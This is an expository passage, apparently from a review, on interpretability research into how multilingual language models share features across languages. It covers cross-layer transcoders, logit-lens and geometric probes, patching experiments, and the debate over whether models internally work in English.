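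These results are compatible with directions that transfer between languages, because a direction combines many dimensions and can work in two languages even if different dimensions respond most strongly in each. Kryvosheieva and colleagues also measured activations at the end of the sentence, after any error had occurred, while Boguraev and colleagues changed activations before the model chose the next word.

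The operation may also determine which components differ between languages. For verb forms, the differences are clearest in late MLP blocks, which help produce the right word. For questions that require combining several facts, *Bridge Routing Heads* (2026) found instead that patching MLP blocks had nearly the same effect for every pair of languages, while the effect of patching attention varied. For translation, *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (2026) found that nine of the ten most important heads in a Llama model ranked in the top 30 for all 56 combinations of source and target language, although Hebrew and Hindi differed more from the rest.

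Icelandic could provide a sharper test of whether the head map depends more on the language or on the operation. It is closely related to Swedish, Danish and Norwegian, but its verbs change with the subject, and it is one of the 24 languages with agreement in the study by Gidi and colleagues. If the operation matters more, Icelandic's head map should resemble the Turkish and Hindi maps more than the Swedish one, after correcting for noise in each map.

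## Features that respond to a meaning in any language

An attention head that two languages share may respond to different content in each, so some researchers compare individual features instead. If one feature is active for "small", "petit" and "小", and changing it has the same effect in all three languages, the model probably represents that meaning independently of language.

### The opposite of "small" in three languages

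Lindsey and colleagues looked for such features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked it to complete "The opposite of 'small' is" in English, French and Chinese, with an opening quotation mark at the end of each prompt. The model answers with a word for "large" in the right language. Lindsey and colleagues divide this computation into an operation (finding an antonym), an operand ("small") and an output language. They then swapped the features for each part separately:

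| Part | Location of the features | Replacement | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | Middle layers, last token | "Synonym" features from an English prompt | A synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
| Operand | Early layers, at the word for "small" | "Hot" features from an English prompt | The opposite of "hot" in the prompt's language |
| Output language | First few layers, last token | Features for another language | The same answer in the other language |

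The first two swaps are the best evidence for shared features, because features taken from English prompts also changed the answer in French and Chinese. The synonym features had to be about four times their normal strength to do this, with a similar threshold in all three languages. The later layers can therefore use the same features whatever the language, although the swap puts the model in a state that ordinary text wouldn't produce.

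The swaps don't show how the model gets from "small" to "large". The antonym features seem to change where attention heads attend, and the method can't trace that step because it treats attention patterns as fixed.

The groups that Lindsey and colleagues call multilingual contain 27 features. Of these, 20 were active on all three prompts, but 10 appeared in all three attribution graphs, which include only the features that contribute significantly to the answer. Some of the other 10 active features may have fallen just below the cutoff for one prompt. Even so, counting active features would make the three circuits look more alike than counting influential ones.

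To see how common shared features are, Lindsey and colleagues compared paragraphs on many topics with their translations. They recorded every feature active anywhere in each version and computed the Jaccard overlap between languages, with unrelated paragraphs as a baseline. Features in the middle layers were shared more often than those in the first and last layers, which were highly language-specific. Claude 3.5 Haiku had more overlap than a smaller model, especially between Chinese and the two languages written in the Latin alphabet. Two models are too few to establish a trend with size, and each has its own set of learned features, which could also affect the overlap.

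English still has a special role in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The shared features for "large" have stronger direct connections to English output words, while output in other languages depends more on additional features that promote words in a specific language. The English quotation mark works partly by suppressing features that would otherwise suppress the English answer. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the shared representation is multilingual and that English is only the default output language.

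### A score for how multilingual a feature is

Three prompts are too few to show how a model's features in general divide between languages. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) measured this across English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*.

Like Lindsey and colleagues, they used cross-layer transcoders. An ordinary transcoder replaces one MLP block, so a concept that matters in ten layers may need a separate feature in each. A cross-layer transcoder lets a feature read from the residual stream at one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

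z_ℓ = ReLU(W_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

m̂_k = Σ D_(ℓ→k) z_ℓ + c_k, summed over all layers ℓ ≤ k

Here h_ℓ is the input to the MLP block in layer ℓ, z_ℓ holds the feature activations, and m̂_k is the reconstructed output of the block in layer k. Training sets the matrices W and D and the constants b and c. ReLU replaces negative values with zero.

To score a feature, Harrasse and colleagues count the short sequences in each language that activate it at least once. If p_l is the share of those sequences that are in language l, the multilingual score is the entropy of these shares, scaled to run from 0 to 1:

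H = −Σ p_l log p_l / log 5

A feature that is equally active in all five languages has p_l = 0.2 for each, so H = ln 5 / ln 5 = 1. A feature with 90% of its activity in one language and 10% in another has an entropy of −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.325, so H = 0.325 / ln 5 = 0.325 / 1.609 = 0.20.

| Distribution of activity | Score |
|---|---|
| One language only | 0 |
| 90% and 10% in two languages | 0.20 |
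| Equal in two languages | 0.43 |
| Equal in English, French and German only | 0.68 |
| Equal in all five | 1 |

The score measures how widely a feature is active, not what it represents. A feature for digits could score close to 1, and one that responded to any text in the Latin alphabet could score 0.68, although neither represents a meaning that translations share. The score also covers only what the transcoder captures. Harrasse and colleagues stopped training their transcoders once these explained more than 70% of the variance in the MLP outputs, so a substantial part of the model's activity may be missing.

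### The same pattern without English

Harrasse and colleagues trained four 12-layer GPT-2-style models on text in five languages. English made up 20%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the text, and the other four languages shared the rest equally. In all four models, the average score was low in the first layers, rose in the middle and fell towards the output. Harrasse and colleagues call this curve U-shaped, but it is an inverted U. Llama-3.2-1B showed a similar pattern, apart from a jump in the last layer that may come from how its transcoder was trained.

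A fifth model was trained on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with no English. Its score also rose and fell, peaking in layers 5 and 6. A model therefore doesn't need English, or any dominant language, to develop widely shared features. Harrasse and colleagues call the pattern a fundamental property of the architecture, but it seems to require at least a certain depth, because it didn't appear in their four-layer models, where every layer had a similar score.

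The late layers contain a few language-specific features that are active on 50% to 100% of the tokens in their language. The average gives more weight to features that are active more often, so these few can pull it down by themselves. The fall in the last layers therefore doesn't mean that most features there belong to one language.

Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, counted features without this weighting. They looked in Llama-3.2-1B for features that were active on more than 10% of tokens in at least one of 15 languages. They treated a feature as specific to one language if it was active less than half as often in every other language. Only 540 of about two million features qualified, mostly in the middle and late layers. Features shared by nine or more languages were concentrated in the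 early and middle layers.

The two studies agree about the late layers but appear to disagree about the first ones, which Harrasse and colleagues found to be language-specific. The 10% threshold probably explains the apparent disagreement, because many features in the first layers respond to a single token, which often belongs to one language but is too rare to pass the threshold.

The depth pattern also depends on the kind of word the model predicts. Harrasse and colleagues traced circuits for content words, such as the word that completes "Winter, spring, summer, and autumn are the four", and found multilingual groups of features in the middle layers. For "It was a piece", which calls for a preposition, the circuits stayed largely language-specific throughout. Prepositions often have no exact equivalent in another language, so the model may have less to share across languages.

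### Changing the output language

The frequent late features also help determine which language the model writes in. Harrasse and colleagues set one language's features to zero and added another's, using the activations those features had on a translated prompt. This moved the answer in the second language much higher in the model's ranking of possible next words. Making it the top prediction usually required also changing other features or searching for the right intervention strength.

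In Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, swapping features in the first few layers was enough. Both results fit a single route from early to late layers, because the late features in Harrasse and colleagues' models depend on earlier features and on the tokens themselves. But the early features may partly result from the prompt format. Harrasse and colleagues also found features that indicated the output language after an opening quotation mark, but these weren't consistently present in other prompts.

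Andrylie and colleagues tested language-specific features across all layers at once. Suppressing one language's features made Llama-3.2-1B worse at predicting text in that language and had relatively little effect on other languages. Strengthening them without a prompt made the model more likely to write in that language, though stronger interventions also produced more incoherent text. When writing code, the model could switch the comments to that language and leave the programming syntax in English.

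### Why shared features don't prevent failures

If the middle layers represent a meaning the same way in every language, a model that answers correctly in English should be able to answer in Arabic too. Harrasse and colleagues give two main reasons it may fail: the tokenizer splits the words into fragments, and the features needed for the answer are too weak.

Their tokeniser learned from equal amounts of text in each language, but it still split Arabic words into an average of 1.97 tokens, compared with 1.53 for English. By their measure, 89% of the Arabic fragments carried no meaning of their own, compared with 58% in English. The first few layers have to reassemble words before the model can connect them to shared features. Languages with more splitting tended to have weaker connections from the input tokens to the features needed for the task (a correlation of −0.82). With only a few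 languages, though, the correlation could reflect other differences between them.

The prompt "The opposite of 'men' is" shows the effect of weak features. In the model trained on 90% English, a group of features related to men and women was active on the English prompt but missing on the Arabic one, and the model failed in Arabic. The group appeared in Arabic when English made up at most half of the training text. Adding the group to the failing model, while suppressing features that copy "men" from the prompt, produced the right answer.

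This intervention shows that the later layers can produce the Arabic word when they receive the right features. It is weaker evidence that the missing group caused the error, because Harrasse and colleagues tried strengths of up to 30 in each direction until they found one that worked. Pushing a model hard enough towards "women" and away from "men" might produce the right answer whatever the cause of the error.

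They also fine-tuned the model on Arabic, Chinese or German, and the features that changed most were in the late layers. These features raised the probability of words in the fine-tuning language. Harrasse and colleagues infer that weak late features had been limiting the model's performance. But late layers influence the next word most directly, so fine-tuning might change them most even if the original problem began in earlier layers.

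### Features for grammar

Grammatical categories are a harder test than "small" and "large", because languages mark them differently. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) studied categories such as number, gender and tense in Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B, using 23 languages. For each category and language, the researchers trained a linear probe on the middle layer, then found the 32 sparse autoencoder features with the most influence on the probe. These sets overlapped by up to 50% between languages. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages with grammatical gender.

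Removing every feature that was in the top set for at least two languages reduced the probes' accuracy in Llama to 61%, which is near chance. Removing only the most multilingual quarter of these features reduced it to 64%. This is partly because the ranking used to choose that quarter also considered how strongly each feature affected the probes.

A model may not use all the information a probe can detect, so Brinkmann and colleagues also changed single features while Llama translated between English, French, German and Turkish. Changing one feature was often enough to turn a present-tense translation into a past-tense one, for example, and it rarely affected other grammatical categories. For some categories, one feature was often not enough, and the strength of the changes had to be tuned for particular languages. Some features that strongly affected the probes had much less effect on the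 model's translations.

The sparse autoencoders in this study were trained mostly on English text. They reconstructed other languages well, but this training could still make grammar look more universal than it is. A feature needed only for Turkish would rarely be active during training, so the autoencoder might never learn it and might represent Turkish only with features that English also uses.

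*Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) compared autoencoders trained only on English text with autoencoders of the same design trained on the same amount of multilingual text, using each to control the language in which a model wrote. In Gemma-2-9B, the multilingual autoencoders gave more reliable control and better text. The differences were smaller in Llama-3.1-8B. These results are a good reason to repeat Brinkmann and colleagues' overlap measurement with a multilingual autoencoder, though they don't show how much the overlaps would change.

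### One language in two scripts

Translation changes the meaning of a sentence slightly as well as its wording. Serbian offers a cleaner comparison, because people write it in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet, and converting between them changes nothing except the letters. Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, compared the features active at the last token of 30 sentences, their paraphrases and 30 unrelated sentences. The table shows averages over five Gemma 3 models:

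| Comparison | Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|
| Same sentence, different scripts | 0.58 |
| Sentence and paraphrase, same script (including English) | 0.54 |
| Sentence and paraphrase, different scripts | 0.47 |
| Unrelated sentences, different scripts | 0.28 |
| Unrelated sentences, Serbian and English | 0.19 |

Karne concludes that a change of script affects the features less than a paraphrase does. The difference is only 0.04, and it probably depends on how heavily the paraphrases reword the originals. The comparison with unrelated sentences is more convincing, especially in large models. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, the same sentence in two scripts had an overlap of 0.50, only slightly above the 0.42 for unrelated sentences. In the 27-billion-parameter model, the figures were 0.65 and 0.21. This supports Lindsey and colleagues' suggestion that larger models share more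 features across alphabets.

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, concluded nearly the opposite, that features depend more on script than on linguistic structure. They converted text in Hindi, Chinese and other languages into the Latin alphabet and identified the features associated with each version. In Llama-3.2-1B, the overlap between the original and converted versions was typically below 0.3, and the overlap between converted text and English was close to zero. Larger models showed the same separation, even though they could translate the converted text reasonably well. Shuffling the words of a sentence changed the features much less than converting its script did.

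Karne counts every feature active on a sentence, whereas Verma and colleagues select only those much more active in one language than in others. A model can represent a sentence's meaning with the same features in both scripts and still use script-dependent features to identify the language. Familiarity may also matter, since Serbian speakers use both alphabets every day, whereas Hindi converted to another script by a program is probably much rarer in training data. Applying Verma and colleagues' selection method to Karne's Serbian sentences would help separate these explanations.

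Karne didn't test whether the shared features affect what the models do. Verma and colleagues did intervene on neurons in Llama-3.2-1B. They took the neurons associated only with Hindi in its native script and set their activity to average values from English text, and the model switched to fluent English. Doing the same to neurons associated with Hindi in both scripts had little effect. Neurons that depend on the script can therefore help determine the output language, even if much of the meaning is represented elsewhere.

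### Shared activity without a shared effect

A feature labeled with one language can also respond to others. Andrylie and colleagues found a "Turkish" feature that also responds to verb endings in Romance languages, and a "Japanese" one that is strongly active on parts of Bulgarian words. Their selection rule counts how often a feature is active in each language, so a feature can be labeled Turkish even if its strongest activations are in Spanish.

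Features that accurately distinguish two languages may not control which one the model writes. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) found that a small set of features captured most of the difference between closely related languages, such as Ukrainian and Russian. None of the features it identified switched the output from one language to the other.

For this reason, the survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) recommends checking whether a matched feature has the predicted effect in each language. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, did this for features that seem to start a translation. They searched for them in four settings:

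- English to Chinese, with instructions in English
- Chinese to English, with instructions in Chinese
- Chinese to Japanese, with instructions in Chinese
- Chinese to Japanese, with instructions in English

In both Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 4B, 22 features appeared in all four settings. Nguyen and colleagues then doubled each feature's activation or set it to zero at the last token of the prompt, and scored the translations with COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality. If a feature starts translation, doubling its activation should raise the score and setting it to zero should lower the score.

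In Gemma 2, only one of the 22 features clearly did this. Doubling it raised the score by 2.3 to 5.2 points in the four settings, and removing it lowered the score by 0.5 to 5.9. Nguyen and colleagues then tested this feature in 23 combinations of source, target and instruction language, including several with no English. In all 23, doubling it raised the score and removing it lowered the score. The other 21 features were just as consistently active across languages, but their effects were small or changed direction between settings.

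Nguyen and colleagues report the same result for Gemma 3, but the evidence is less clear. By a count of the published results, seven of the 22 features changed the score in the expected direction in all four settings. The feature they single out differs from the other six mainly in how far the score fell when it was removed (3.3 to 4.2 points). Removing another feature lowered the score by 10 to 20 points, but doubling it also lowered the score, so it matters for translation in all four settings but doesn't act as a switch that starts a translation.

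## Whether multilingual models pass through English

Even the features that Claude 3.5 Haiku shares between languages favour English output words, and researchers disagree about what this kind of advantage means. One view is that a model translates the prompt into English, works out the answer in English and translates it back. Another is that the model works in a space common to all its languages, but its states in that space are closer to English words than to words in other languages. A third view is that whether a model passes through English depends on the model and on how researchers read its states.

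Whether a model passes through English affects how much of a mechanism stays the same when a prompt is translated. If the model computed in English, translation would change only the steps before and after that computation. But sharing mechanisms across languages doesn't require English, since models trained without it also develop features shared across many languages.

### Reading intermediate layers as words

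Much of the evidence comes from the logit lens. A language model normally multiplies only its final state by an output matrix U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The logit lens does the same with the state h after an earlier layer:

p = softmax(U · norm(h))

Here norm is the model's final normalisation step, and p contains the probability each token would have if the model produced its output from that layer.

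Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, turned these token probabilities into a score for each language. Because a word can start with several different tokens, they added up the probabilities of all the tokens that could begin it:

P(English) = P("f") + P("fl") + P("flow") + P("flower") + …

The sum also includes versions with a leading space. For Chinese, it covers 花 and the token for the first byte of that character. The scores for different languages needn't add up to 1, because most tokens in the vocabulary begin neither word. Since "fl" could begin either "flower" or the French "fleur", Wendler and colleagues dropped words that start alike in the two languages when French was the output language.

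They tested Llama 2, a family of Meta models from 2023 whose training text was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese. A typical prompt listed four French words with their Chinese translations, then gave "fleur" and an opening quotation mark. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the logit lens gave nearly uniform probabilities over the vocabulary in the first 40 of 80 layers. From about layer 41 to layer 70, it gave "flower" a higher probability than the Chinese translation, 花, which became more probable in the last ten layers.

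The same sequence appeared in all three model sizes and with other output languages. The main exception was when the model only had to repeat a Chinese word. In that task, Chinese rose alongside English. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the detour through English is weaker for words that are a single token, as all their Chinese words were. Their Estonian results fit this poorly, because Estonian also overtook English in the middle layers of the repetition task, even though only one of the 99 Estonian words was a single token.

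Wendler and colleagues propose that Llama 2 works with concepts, and that English words lie closest to those concepts because English dominated training. They don't conclude that the model translates into English. Until layer 70, its states lined up with the output vectors only about 20% as closely as those vectors lined up with one another. The figure then rose to 30%. Most of a middle-layer state therefore points in directions that have little effect on the next token, and the logit lens can't detect what those directions contain.

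### English nouns and French grammar

In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) applied the logit lens to longer text in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. When Llama-3.1-70B continued a French sentence about a boat, the English words "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared in its intermediate layers before it wrote the French words. No English equivalents appeared before the grammatical words "du" and "le".

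Schut and colleagues had four models write 720 sentences each and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in the intermediate layers. For Mandarin, it appeared for 71% of words in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B, which its developers trained on 23 languages. In Llama and Aya, the English equivalent often appeared for nouns and verbs but rarely for prepositions and articles.

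This test is lenient, because a model with more layers has more chances to produce a match. Some matches are also uninformative, because words such as "water" are the same in English and Dutch. Schut and colleagues suggest that smaller models may rely more on English, but Aya has half as many parameters as Llama and the lowest share of any model. The mix of languages in the training data fits the ranking better, though it doesn't explain the difference between Mixtral and Llama, which were both trained on plenty of French and German.

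They also steered the models towards 72 topic words by adding the difference between activations on contrasting texts. Steering vectors computed from English sentences worked best, even when the model was writing in another language. Schut and colleagues argue that if the space were truly universal, vectors from every language should work equally well.

The result could arise without an English space if the model processes English sentences better than those in other languages. Its activations on English sentences would then give the cleanest estimate of a concept, even one that all languages share.

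Another of their experiments fits a shared space better. They blended a model's states for "The capital of Canada is" and its translation in various proportions. Accuracy generally stayed between the accuracies for the two languages, while the language of the answer changed. We would expect this if both states contained the same fact plus a separate component for the language. The blended states produced answers in English more often than in the other language, so English still had an advantage when the model produced words.

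### Three probes that disagree

Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, asked whether the evidence for English depends on the probe. They compared three methods in up to 12 models and 27 languages:

- **Logit lens:** apply the model's output matrix to the intermediate state.
- **Tuned lens:** first adjust the state with a map that has learned, for each layer, to predict the final state. Then apply the output matrix.
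- **Geometric probe:** find the language whose typical states at that layer are most like this one.

For the geometric probe, they fitted a Gaussian distribution N to each language's states, with mean μ and covariance Σ. The probability of language ℓ is then

q(ℓ) = N(h; μ_ℓ, Σ_ℓ) / Σₖ N(h; μₖ, Σₖ)

where the sum in the denominator runs over all the candidate languages.

In one comparison, researchers gave the models exam questions in ten languages other than English. For the two lenses, they generated short continuations from the intermediate states and had a classifier identify the language of each continuation. The logit lens gave English much more probability than the other two methods did. The gap between the logit lens and the geometric probe was largest in models with moderate multilingual ability, such as Llama-3.1-8B. In Apertus-8B, one of the most multilingual models in the study,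 both the logit lens and the probe gave English little probability.

English also weakened in more multilingual models when Bayazit and colleagues used the same kind of word translation task as Wendler and colleagues. They ranked models by their accuracy on exam questions in many languages:

| Model | Exam accuracy | English in the translation task |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 27.7% | Strong competitor to the target language |
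| Aya-23-8B | 40.1% | Weaker |
| Apertus-8B | 53.1% | Weaker still, and the target language rises earlier |

These models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of multilingual training. Unlike Wendler and colleagues, Bayazit and colleagues kept words whose first token is the same as in the English version, so one token can count towards two languages.

*LINGUAMAP* (Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt et al., 2026) used the logit lens and found an even larger contrast between models. In Qwen-3-32B, English dominated until about layer 55, whatever the language of the prompt. In Bloom-7.1B, English stayed below 10% when the whole prompt was in another language. In both models, the middle-layer states for a question and its English translation were very similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 to 0.99 in Bloom. A model's states can therefore be similar across languages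 without decoding as English. The similarity is weaker evidence of shared meaning, because unrelated prompts can also produce similar average states.

### How a state can decode as English without resembling English text

The logit lens compares a state with output words, while the geometric probe compares it with other states. A made-up model whose states have only three numbers shows how the two can disagree. The first number represents the concept of a flower, the second the language of the next word, and the third the language of the surrounding text. The output matrix ignores the third number:

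| | Concept | Next word | Surrounding text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output vector for "flower" | 3 | −1 | 0 |
| Output vector for 花 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Typical state on English text | 2 | 0 | −5 |
| Typical state on Chinese text | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| State we want to read | 2 | 0 | 4 |

The last state is 1 unit from the typical Chinese state and 9 from the typical English one, so the geometric probe would classify it as Chinese. But the logits are 2 × 3 = 6 for "flower" and 2 × 2 = 4 for 花. If these were the only two words, the logit lens would give "flower" a probability of 88%. "Flower" gets the higher logit because its output vector has the larger concept component. Wendler and colleagues explain the advantage of English in Llama 2 the same way.

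Suppose the later layers raise the second number to 2. The logits become 4 for "flower" and 6 for 花, and the model answers in Chinese. A tuned lens could learn that this change usually follows a high third number, and would then decode the original state as 花. The three probes would disagree even though the model never translates into English.

None of the probes settles the question. The tuned lens is trained to predict the model's final answer, so it can miss a real intermediate step in English. Wendler and colleagues avoided it for this reason. The geometric probe is trained on the model's states for ordinary text in each language, which makes it good at recognising the language of the input. Its probabilities also have to add up to 1, so it divides all the probability among the candidate languages even if a state resembles none of them. That may be why it sometimes assigned Apertus's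 states to languages that were neither English nor the language of the question.

The geometric probe doesn't always contradict the logit lens. In Aya-23-8B, it temporarily assigned more states to English partway through the model. Bayazit and colleagues note that there is no ground truth for the language of an internal state, so their comparison can't show which probe is right.

### Changing the concept and the language separately

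Patching can show what later layers do with a state, which none of these probes can. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, took two word translation prompts that differed in both concept and language. One asked Llama 2 7B to translate the German for "book" into Italian, and the other asked it to translate the French for "lemon" into Chinese. They copied the residual stream at the last token from the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time:

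| Patched layer (of 32) | Most probable answer |
|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| 12 to 16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 17 to 31 | "Book" in Italian |

From layer 12, the last token carries the output language but not yet the concept. In a second experiment, Dumas and colleagues patched the word being translated instead of the last token, at a chosen layer and all later ones. When the patch started at layer 15 or earlier, the model answered "book" in Chinese. The two experiments changed the language and the concept independently of each other.

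This leaves open whether the German and French words for "book" have the same representation. Dumas and colleagues therefore averaged the states for one concept over five pairs of input and output languages and inserted the average. If the languages represented the concept in incompatible ways, averaging should interfere with the translation. Instead, the average made the right translation more probable than a state from a single language pair did. Averaging over different example lists in the same two languages didn't help, so the benefit came from combining languages. The average also worked better in the other models they tested with this method, including Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B.

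The averaging experiment is good evidence for a shared representation, but it can't show that the representation is neutral between languages. If Llama 2 converted every input word into English, the states from different languages would also match, so their average would still work.

The order of events in Llama 2 7B is better evidence against literal translation, in which the model would produce an English answer first and then choose the output language. The last token encodes the output language from layer 12, but the logit lens finds English words there only in the second half of the layers. A state that decodes as "flower" therefore already contains the information that the answer should be in Chinese.

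This order may not hold for every task. Dumas and colleagues mention parallel work on recalling facts, which found that the concept came before the language. The stage at which the model answered "lemon" in Italian was less pronounced in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B, which suggests that concept and language overlap more in those models. All the concepts were simple and easy to picture, so the experiments don't cover ideas that are hard to translate.

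### Good and bad translations of the same sentence

In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) extended this kind of patching to whole sentences. They looked for sentences that a model translates well in one direction and badly in another. For example, Gemma-3-4B might translate a sentence well from Hindi to English but badly from Kashmiri to English. The meaning is the same in both cases, so a state from the good run may contain what the bad run lacks.

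Each prompt had five example translations and ended with the name of the output language and a colon. Qian and Scherrer changed the residual stream at that colon, one layer at a time, and only while the model chose the first token of its translation. They used four kinds of donor state:

- **Matched:** the state from the good translation of the same sentence
- **Shuffled:** the state from the good translation of a different sentence
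- **Mean:** the average state over all the good translations, rescaled to a normal length
- **Mean difference:** the average good state minus the average bad state, added to the existing state instead of replacing it

Only the matched state contains the meaning of the particular sentence. If all four states have the same effect, that effect must come from something the good runs share, such as the output language.

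They first tested six pairs of directions in which the good translation was into English and the bad one into another language. The table shows how much each patch increased the output's similarity to a reference translation in English, on a scale of 0 to 100 based mainly on shared character sequences:

| Donor | Layer 15 | Layer 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | 8.0 | 28.5 |
| Shuffled | 7.8 | 28.5 |
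| Mean | 5.8 | 31.8 |
| Mean difference | 6.7 | 29.4 |

All four donors made the model switch to English at about the same point, and a state from the wrong sentence worked as well as one from the right sentence. At layer 17, however, the matched donor did better than the shuffled one, 36.1 to 31.8.

Pairs with the same output language give a cleaner test of content, because the output language cannot switch. In these pairs too, the matched donor began to help at layer 17, while the shuffled donor made translations worse.

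The sharpest change came in a reading test. Qian and Scherrer selected 943 multiple-choice questions that Gemma answered correctly in one language and wrongly in another. Accuracy with the matched donor rose from 0.22 at layer 16 to 0.71 at layer 17, while accuracy with the shuffled and mean donors never rose far above the 0.25 expected from guessing. The model only had to output a letter, which was the same in both languages. The jump therefore shows by which layer the answer reaches the last token, but the model may have understood the passage in an earlier layer.

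Sparse autoencoder features also showed a change at layer 17. When Qian and Scherrer removed the features specific to each sentence from the matched state, the patch worked 4.6 points better at layer 16 but 3.6 points worse at layer 17 and 18.5 points worse at layer 28. Removing the same amount of activity from randomly chosen features gave worse results at every layer.

### How strong the evidence for an English default is

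The switch alone doesn't establish that the layer-16 effect is an English default, as Qian and Scherrer call it. Every donor in those six pairs came from a prompt with an instruction to use English, so the patch may have transferred that instruction.

Donors from prompts that asked for other languages provide better evidence. Most had no effect on the output language before layers 22 to 24, and even then the effect was often small. At most, 44% of outputs switched from Khmer to Chinese, 12% from Nynorsk (a written form of Norwegian) to Swedish, and 8% from Ukrainian to Russian. A request for English therefore transfers earlier and more strongly than a request for most other languages.

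The logit lens gives further support without any patching. When Gemma translated from English into Nynorsk, English function words such as articles had a probability of about 1% at layer 16, 47% at layer 22 and 3% at layer 33. The English sentence in the prompt could itself have made English words more likely. The result also differs from what Schut and colleagues found for grammatical words in Llama and Aya, perhaps because it concerns only the first word of a translation. The default may not be specific to English. Qian and Scherrer describe it as favouring English and other high-resource languages in the Latin alphabet, although only one of their pairs tested a switch to German.

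They repeated the experiments in two larger models:

| | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | 34 | 32 | 32 |
| Switch to English | 16 | 18 | 13 |
| Content | 17 | 19 | 14 |
| Specific non-English language | 24 | 28 | 24 |
| Advantage of matched over shuffled donor at the English layer | −0.02 | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| Same advantage at the content layer | 4.43 | 3.63 | 2.06 |

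The order was the same in all three but less clear in Llama. There, the switch to English developed gradually over layers 10 to 13, and the matched donor already had a small, statistically significant advantage at layer 13.

The finding that specific languages appear late seems to conflict with the results of Dumas and colleagues, who switched the answer from Chinese to Italian at layer 12 of Llama 2 7B. But they measured only the first token of one word. Qian and Scherrer changed the first step of a whole sentence, while the rest of the prompt still named the original language. A model could start in Swedish and return to Nynorsk a few words later, which would count as a failed switch. Recording the probability of the first token in each language would show whether this explains the difference.

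### Right answers in the wrong language

The late choice of language may help explain why models sometimes solve a problem but reply in the wrong language. Tamo and colleagues gave Qwen-3-32B maths problems written entirely in English, French or Japanese. On average, only 66% of its replies were in the language of the problem.

They then fine-tuned just the last two layers on 2,500 business questions with reasoning and answers in the language of the question. The share of maths replies in the right language rose to 99%, as it did when they fine-tuned the whole model. Accuracy on the maths problems rose from 67% to 87%, compared with 91% for the fully tuned model. The states that reach the last two layers therefore contain enough information to answer in the right language, but before fine-tuning those layers often didn't use it to do so.

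Tamo and colleagues also report that the middle layers' similarity across languages didn't change, and treat this as evidence that the fine-tuning affected only language control. But those layers were frozen, so their activations on the same prompts couldn't have changed. The increase in accuracy suggests the tuning changed more than the language of the replies.

### An English default and reasoning in English

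A model that defaults to English words may not reason in English. The default appears at the position where the model is about to produce a word, and it could work like a general bias toward English words that later layers override. To show that a model reasons in English, researchers would have to find intermediate steps in English form and show that the answer depends on that form.

Qian and Scherrer patch only the last token of the prompt, so their experiments can't test those steps. In Gemma, content has an effect at that token from layer 17, but the model may have computed it earlier, at the tokens of the sentence. In Llama 2 7B, the concept was still available at the word being translated until about layer 15, before it had reached the last token. "Language before content" therefore describes the order in which information becomes usable at the last token, which may differ from the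 order in which the model computes it.

One possible test would use words that share an English translation, such as the French "banque" (a bank that holds money) and "rive" (the bank of a river). If a model passed only the English word on to its later layers, it should sometimes confuse the two in French prompts, whereas a model that passed on the meaning should distinguish them, even if its intermediate states for both words decode as "bank".

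Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, looked for signs of English during reasoning. They tested three Qwen models trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The models had to solve grade-school maths problems in 11 languages, reasoning in the language of each problem. The largest model got about 20% of the problems right in English, French and Chinese before it had written any reasoning, so it does part of the work internally.

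Within each model, logit lens curves tracking the rank of the correct number at each layer were very similar across languages. This suggests that the answer emerges at similar depths. But a number looks the same in every language, so the curves don't indicate whether the preceding steps were in English.

Liu and colleagues base their claim of an "English-centered" pathway on a comparison of hidden states. For the same problem, hidden states were more similar to the English ones in high-resource languages such as German than in Swahili or Telugu. In German, this similarity hardly depended on whether the model solved the problem, so reaching the same answer in both languages can't explain it. In Thai, the similarity was higher when the model solved the problem.

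A model would produce much the same pattern if it represented problems in a language-neutral space, and did so more accurately in languages it handled well. Liu and colleagues did compare each language's similarity to English with its average similarity to the other languages, but that average includes Swahili and Telugu, which may lower it for reasons unrelated to English. It would be fairer to test whether German states are closer to English ones than to Spanish or Chinese ones.
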